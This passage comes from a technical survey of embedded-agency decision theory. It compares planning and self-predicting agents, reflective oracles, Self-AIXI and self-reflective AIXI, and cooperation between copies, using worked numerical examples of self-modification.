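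The agent's average loss can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. For example, if it lost 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 100 errors after 10,000 rounds, an average loss of 0.01 per round. In any of those rounds it might still strictly prefer to rewrite itself, and one bad rewrite could be permanent. An average loss that tends to zero is therefore a weaker guarantee than the original theorem gives.

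Learning does not remove the need for action coordination, and the paper offers three ways to secure it. The first assumes that one response is best here whatever the agent does there, and that the agent's response here is no evidence about its response there. To show why the second condition is necessary, the paper gives an example with these values:

| | Response p there | Response q there |
|---|---|---|
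| Action x here | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action y here | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action x is better by 0.1 in both columns. But if the agent expects to choose q whenever it chooses x, and p whenever it chooses y, then x is worth 0.2 and y is worth 0.8. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the agent's other response in place of the prediction. The condition is strong for UDT, because two runs of the same algorithm can easily be evidence about each other.

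The second way drops the condition about evidence and requires only that the action the agent actually takes in one place be best whatever it does in the other. The guarantee then covers only situations where this is true, and the best overall policy may lie outside them. Neither way covers the button problem, where the best choice for each press always depends on the other press.

The third way is for the agent to commit itself to exploring. It tries every combination of responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. If each combination has a stable average reward, the agent learns which is best without any further condition on the table of values. It can learn what a rewrite would be worth without rewriting itself, because fine-grained fairness lets it try the look-alike action together with the response that the rewrite would force. As the paper notes, this method works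 only in a sequential model, since an agent that chooses once cannot explore.

Exploration can handle the button problem, but the learner in the proof has an advantage over a UDT 1.0 agent because in each round it picks both responses from a single table of estimated values for pairs of responses. It therefore optimizes the two together, much as UDT 1.1 would, and largely avoids the question of whether one decision point can trust another. The paper also keeps the restriction to one overwritten response per modification and leaves open what happens if a successor has its own separate system for forming beliefs.

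### Labelled actions and action pairs

In the model of Everitt, Filan and their co-authors, each action pairs a world action with the name of the next policy, because there are too many policies to include directly. Demski and colleagues avoid the same problem by fixing the set of actions in advance and attaching a list of changes to some of them.

| | Action pairs | Labelled actions |
|---|---|---|
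| What a modification changes | The whole policy or the utility function | The listed responses |
| When the agent can modify itself | At every step | Wherever the problem offers a self-modifying action |
| If two modifications conflict | The later one takes effect | The model excludes the problem |
| What the environment may react to | The actions performed | The whole effective policy |
| What the main guarantee requires | Perfect planning | For UDT 1.0, trust in choices not yet worked out |

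Action pairs can represent changes that labelled actions cannot. If a chess program gives itself a new goal, a model with action pairs treats it as a different kind of agent, and one can ask whether it judges the future by its old goal or its new one. A model with labelled actions shows only the program's altered responses. Tětek and colleagues describe a gradual decline in which each program names a slightly worse successor. Labelled actions can represent this decline only as one long list of changed responses.

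The labelled-action theorems also do not cover the ignorant agent, which expects to keep following its present policy after a rewrite. Such a robot would value soldering, entering and cleaning at −1.1, because it would expect to enter the irradiated room. Its effective policy is worth 1.9, so the robot violates policy fairness. Policy fairness is a condition on the agent's own expectations rather than on the world, despite its name, so it requires the agent to foresee what a rewrite will do to it.

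Labelled actions are better suited than action pairs to modelling problems with predictors. With action pairs, modification-independence prevents the environment from reacting to the policy an agent names, so the theorem does not cover a program that rewrites itself to get a favourable prediction. Labelled actions let the predictor respond to the whole effective policy, including what it prescribes for observations that never occur.

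In a finite problem, one can express a switch to a new policy as labelled actions by listing the new response to every later observation. The first theorem covers such lists, but its agent chooses all its responses in one calculation. The third theorem allows an agent to trust choices it cannot predict, but covers only lists with a single entry.

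## Agents that predict their own future actions

In Demski and colleagues' third theorem, the agent trusts its later choices because it knows the rule that will produce them. An agent can also learn about its later choices from experience, as it learns about the rest of its world, and then predict them instead of planning them. This makes it more realistic about changes to itself, but it can also distrust itself too much to begin a good plan.

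### Planning and predicting compared

A planner and a predictor can agree completely about how the world responds to actions. Write Q(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h. Both agents choose the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [r + γV(hae)]

where r is the reward in the percept e. They differ in how they calculate V, the value of everything that comes later:

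- Planning: V(h) = the maximum of Q(h, a) over all actions a
- Predicting: V(h) = Σₐ P(a | h) × Q(h, a)

Here P(a | h) is the probability the agent assigns to taking action a after history h. The planner maximizes over actions at every future history. The one-step-ahead agent maximizes only over its next action and uses P(a | h) to average over later ones. The two methods agree if the agent's next action is its last, or if the agent is certain that it will always take the best action.

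Wyeth discusses one case that favours predicting and one that favours planning. The first is the robot in the irradiated building, described earlier. Suppose that staying out of an irradiated room is worth 3, cleaning the room properly is worth 10, and misbehaving inside it costs 20. On past visits the robot misbehaved 40 per cent of the time. A planner values entering at 10, because it plans to clean properly once inside. Its past failures teach it only that misbehaving is costly, which it already knew. In Wyeth's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". A one-step-ahead agent values entering at

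0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and stays out.

The second case is *sink or swim*, which Wyeth credits to the forum user Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0, arriving is worth 10 and drowning costs 90. A planner jumps in and swims. A one-step-ahead agent that has never been in the water may be only 85 per cent sure that it would swim, and then jumping is worth

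0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−90) = −5

The agent stays on the shore unless it is more than 90 per cent sure that it would swim after jumping. If it did jump, it would certainly swim, since 10 is better than −90, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

| | Planner | One-step-ahead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiated room | Enters, averages −2 | Stays out, gets 3 |
| Sink or swim | Jumps and swims, gets 10 | Stays put, gets 0 |

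An agent could compromise by planning its next k actions and predicting the rest, as some agents in Meulemans and colleagues' paper do. With k = 2, the agent plans both the jump and the swim, so it crosses. But it also plans to enter the irradiated room and behave well there, so it repeats the planner's mistake. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

### When something changes the agent's actions

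Wyeth models radiation and similar faults as *action corruption*. The agent selects an action, and a function f, which may depend on the history, determines which action actually happens. Overheating can also corrupt actions. If heavy computation heats a computer until it makes unintended decisions, a planner will not foresee those decisions.

A one-step-ahead agent needs no extra mechanism for this, because it predicts what it actually does. If f leaves every action at least some fixed positive probability, and the agent's beliefs include the true combination of world, agent and corruption, then its estimate of each action's value approaches the correct value, which accounts for later corruption.

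The rule works less well for the present action, which it assumes the agent controls. If each command has a small, equal chance of turning into any other action, the best action is still the best command. But if someone has crossed a robot's steering wires, a robot that wants to go left selects "left" and always goes right. An earlier design of Wyeth's, *hardened AIXI*, tracks which actions really happened and can learn to select "right". Wyeth accepts the simpler agent's answer as reasonable, on the grounds that a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants.

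### Why an ideal agent cannot ordinarily predict itself

A learner's predictions become accurate if its initial beliefs give the true process some positive weight, a condition called a *grain of truth*. If that weight is 1/1,024, the learner's total expected prediction error over its lifetime is at most 10 bits. But an agent that predicts itself is part of the process it predicts, so to meet this condition, its beliefs must include a world containing an agent with those same beliefs.

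As explained earlier, none of AIXI's candidate environments contains AIXI. Adding the agent to the list doesn't help, because the longer list changes the agent's predictions and therefore its best actions, which makes it a different agent from the one that was added.

More computing power does not solve the problem. Suppose the candidate programs may consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains that if the oracle's answers are fixed, the best predictor of these programs needs a stronger oracle. The best predictor of programs that use the stronger oracle needs a still stronger one, and so on, so none of these classes of programs contains its own best predictor.

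The underlying obstacle is that a program can consult a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite. Suppose program T asks an oracle whether T will output 1 with probability above one half. T outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so either fixed answer is wrong.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above a given number p. The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability of each.

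For program T, suppose the oracle answers yes with probability y. T then outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. The only consistent value is y = 0.5, because T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer such a question at random. If y were 0.3, for example, T would output 1 with probability 0.7, which is above one half, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, contradicting y = 0.3.

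Some programs run forever without producing an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle assigns the output 1 some probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question about the program accordingly. This gives every program a complete set of predictions. A predictor built from a weighted list of all these programs is itself on the list, so it can predict agents that rely on it.

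An agent can read off a probability by repeatedly halving the range. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and after ten questions it knows the answer to within about a thousandth. It can also use the oracle to choose. In an example from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which introduced the device, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Scale these to utilities of 1 and 0.75, and consider a program that outputs 1 with probability

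0.5 + (0.75 − 1)/2 = 0.375

The program outputs 1 with probability below one half because action 1 is worse. If the agent asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes action 0. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, so the agent may choose at random too.

The agent in that paper follows CDT by comparing what would happen if its decision-making component output 0 or 1. Reflective oracles therefore allow an agent to predict its own actions, but they don't determine how it should use those predictions.

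No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate some of them more and more closely, although it cannot compute how close it has come. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers about programs that never stop. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents all use the same oracle. Assuming a single oracle is easier to defend when one agent uses it to predict both itself and its surroundings.

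Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can also learn a pattern that covers only part of its input. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. The standard predictor used in AIXI can fail to learn this pattern. An agent's history similarly alternates between actions and percepts, so the result suggests that the agent could learn how the world responds to its actions even if it could not predict the actions themselves.

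### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, which replaces AIXI's search through possible futures with the one-step-ahead rule. They wanted to explain why self-prediction works in practice. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search for good moves and train a network to predict the moves the search will choose, so later searches need less computation.

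Self-AIXI has two separate sets of beliefs. One is a weighted list of environments, which it updates on its percepts. The other is a weighted list of policies it might be following, which it updates on its actions.

Suppose a robot starts each day one, two or three rooms away from a charger. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, −2 for each move, and 0 for stopping. At first, the robot predicts that it will move on from any room with probability 0.2.

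- One room away, moving is worth −2 + 10 = 8, so it moves.
- Two rooms away, moving is worth −2 + 0.2 × 8 = −0.4, so it stops.

On days when the robot starts one room away, it sees itself move every time. Once it is sure that it will move from there, moving from two rooms away is worth −2 + 8 = 6, so it does that too. Once it has learned this, moving from three rooms away is worth −2 + 6 = 4. The robot therefore behaves as if it had planned three steps ahead, although it never plans more than one.

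The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's along the histories that Self-AIXI produces, as measured by the agent's own beliefs about the environment. The theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's policy is on its own list of policies, which Catt and colleagues did not prove for any interesting list. Wyeth and colleagues supply such a list by giving the policies access to a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

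Wyeth and colleagues also found a problem in the formula for an action's value, which averages over the policies on the list without first updating on the action under consideration. Suppose the agent on the island thinks it is equally likely to be bold or timid. A bold agent jumps with probability 0.95 and always swims, while a timid one jumps with probability 0.05 and always sinks. Without the update, jumping is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. But jumping is strong evidence of being bold, so with the update, jumping is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5. Wyeth and colleagues describe an agent that skips the update as a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. They think the formula is probably a slip, because it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

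### The disputed condition

The second assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Define the *shortfall* after a history as the best value achievable from there minus the value that the agent's forecast of itself implies. Catt and colleagues call a policy *sensible off-policy* if, from some step on,

expected shortfall after the worst action ≤ (1 + α) × expected shortfall after the agent's own action

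where the worst action is the one with the largest shortfall and 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent larger than the second.

The proof uses this condition to turn a statement about one step into a statement about the whole future. As the agent gets better at predicting itself, it gains less and less by improving on its forecast for a single step. If that gain is below β, the condition implies that the expected shortfall is below

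β/(1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β, so the shortfall disappears as β does.

Sink or swim violates the condition. After a jump, the agent could get 10 but expects −5, so the shortfall is 15. If no further decisions follow staying, the shortfall after staying is 0. The robot with the charger avoids this problem only because it sometimes starts in the nearer rooms. Similarly, the island agent would learn to trust itself if someone pushed it into the water.

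The condition only has to hold eventually, so one such choice early on would not matter, but if new ones keep arising, the condition could be violated forever. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth, who calls the condition "reasonable off-policy", objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues adapt it to their own agents and report that it fails for beliefs that cover all computable worlds and favour simple ones. A universal agent is supposed to have beliefs of this kind, so the conjecture looks doubtful in the most important case.

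Meulemans and colleagues can drop the condition for agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes. Such agents would eventually plan to jump and swim, but they would also return to planning their behaviour in irradiated rooms.

### An experiment with self-prediction

Catt and colleagues tested the idea with two programs that approximate AIXI by simulating possible futures. In these simulations, one program chose its later actions at random, and the other drew them from a learned model of its own behaviour. Each program ran once for 10,000 steps in each of five small environments, with 500 simulations per decision. Both also took random actions, 20 per cent of the time at first and less often later. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

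| Environment | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-predicting program did clearly better in the last three environments, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the first two. With a single run of each, some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment does not test the convergence theorem directly, because both programs still searched several steps ahead. It suggests that a model of one's own behaviour improves performance when search is limited. Earlier work had shown that the program with random later actions can also reach optimal performance, given more computing and data.

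### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's own proposal, *self-reflective AIXI*, uses a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A reflective oracle supplies the predictions, and the agent follows the one-step-ahead rule. Its beliefs give every finite history a positive probability, so conditioning on an unlikely action never produces 0/0. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. The agent would then have to value every other action using its beliefs about a case it considers very unlikely.

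With a reflective oracle, combining the two sets of beliefs changes the probability of each history by at most a constant factor. If the factor is 1,000, about ten bits of evidence can outweigh the difference. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. However, the agents get evidence only about what happens, so they may continue to disagree about the results of actions they never take.

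Wyeth also tried to replace the off-policy condition with a simpler one, *self-trust*. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the agent assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is in that environment and will keep following its own rule. The proposed theorem was that the agent's policy is nearly optimal if δ is small enough.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, and the notice was still there in May 2026. The proof assumes that the agent's estimate for each action reflects the best the agent could do afterwards. This assumption can fail because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take.

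In sink or swim, suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in the true world and follows its own rule, and that this rule keeps it on the shore. A jump would prove this hypothesis false, so the agent's expectations about what follows a jump come entirely from the remaining 1 per cent of its beliefs. Those beliefs may imply that it would sink. If they do, the agent values jumping at −90 and stays on the shore, as the main hypothesis predicted, and it would do the same if it were 99.9 per cent sure.

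Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks it might be fixable with a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle. Kusum's later work, for which Wyeth was a mentor, addresses prediction but not how an agent should act.

### One set of beliefs about self and world

Meulemans and colleagues also give their *embedded Bayesian agents* joint beliefs. Each hypothesis is a universe, as defined earlier, and the agent updates on its actions and its percepts. Its actions can therefore change its beliefs about the rest of the world, including other agents that may resemble it.

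Their ideal agent follows an *embedded best response*. It uses its joint beliefs to calculate the probability of each percept given the history and the next action, then finds the best policy for a world with those probabilities. This is action-evidential theory with full planning. They choose it over causal theory because it fits machine-learning models, as mentioned earlier, and because it lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which gives agents new ways to cooperate. They set aside policy-evidential and functional decision theory as hard to formalise in their setting.

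The embedded best response ignores the agent's forecasts of its own later actions. An agent that follows it plans as though it will control everything it does in the irradiated room, so it can still enter the room even if it includes itself in its model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues also define a one-step planner that uses these forecasts.

### Cooperation between similar agents

They illustrate cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as the earlier one: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The players care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation.

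Each starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a list of possible policies. If c is its current probability that the other is a copy, and q is the chance that an independent player would cooperate, then:

- cooperating is worth 2c + (1 − c) × 2q
- defecting is worth c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2q)

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

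The players are in fact copies, so they always make the same move, and every matching move raises c. Suppose that α is 0.1, that 5 per cent of the policies on the list, by weight, keep defecting forever if the other player does, and that half of the rest stop defecting in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an independent player would have defected throughout | Probability of a copy | Next move |
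|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.17 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fifth round on. But if α were 0.04, they would defect forever. Some independent players never stop defecting, so mutual defection can provide only limited evidence that the other player is a copy. With these figures, α must be above 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, for them to start cooperating.

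The outcome therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. They prove that beliefs favouring short descriptions always link the agent's policy to its environment to some degree, but not that the link will be strong enough to produce cooperation in any particular case.

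Their general theorems do not guarantee cooperation either. In a repeated game with known rewards, agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's beliefs give some weight to the truth and some probability to every action. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If the agents also share the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they agree on what would follow if one of them acted differently. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection between twins can be embedded equilibria.

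In more general environments, where agents also have to learn their rewards, the subjective version excludes almost nothing, because for any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies an equilibrium. For example, each agent might believe that any departure from its present behaviour would be catastrophic, and so, like the agent on the shore, never try one and find out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore more actively, though they have not yet worked out how an agent with joint beliefs should do so.

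A dualistic agent can imitate the cooperators in this setting if it believes, with the same probability α, that its environment copies whatever it does. It then falsely believes that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate, but an observer could not detect this mistake from its moves alone. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a high α is easier to justify for an agent that believes it has a copy than for one that believes in such an odd environment.

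### Self-modification as a change to predict

None of these models has a separate kind of action for self-modification. Whether an agent rewrites its program or radiation alters it, the change appears in the model as different behaviour afterwards. The agent takes the change into account only to the extent that its decisions use forecasts of that behaviour.

| Agent | Beliefs about itself | Later actions | Use of a predicted change in its behaviour |
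|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | Planned | None |
| Self-AIXI | Separate from beliefs about the world | Predicted | In every decision |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Joint with beliefs about the world | Predicted | In every decision |
| Embedded best response | Joint | Planned | None when planning |
| k-step planner | Joint | Planned for k steps, then predicted | Only beyond the k steps |

The chess program described earlier can submit a command that would ruin its play. A one-step-ahead agent that predicts this correctly does not submit the command, and neither would a realistic agent. An agent that plans all its later moves expects to keep playing well even if it submits the command, so it is indifferent to doing so, like an ignorant agent.

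The realistic agent knew from the start what each modification would do. A one-step-ahead agent has to learn this, and it may have no experience of the change in question. Suppose the program earns 0.6 a step, the discount factor is 0.9, and an upgrade would raise its reward to 0.8 a step from the next step on. Carrying on is worth 6, and accepting is really worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8. But if the agent thinks there is an even chance that the upgrade would instead cut its reward to 0.1 a step, it values accepting at

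0.6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.65

and refuses. It could learn from watching similar programs accept the upgrade, if its beliefs connect their behaviour to its own.

These models also barely cover rewriting a program to make it think faster or better. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.
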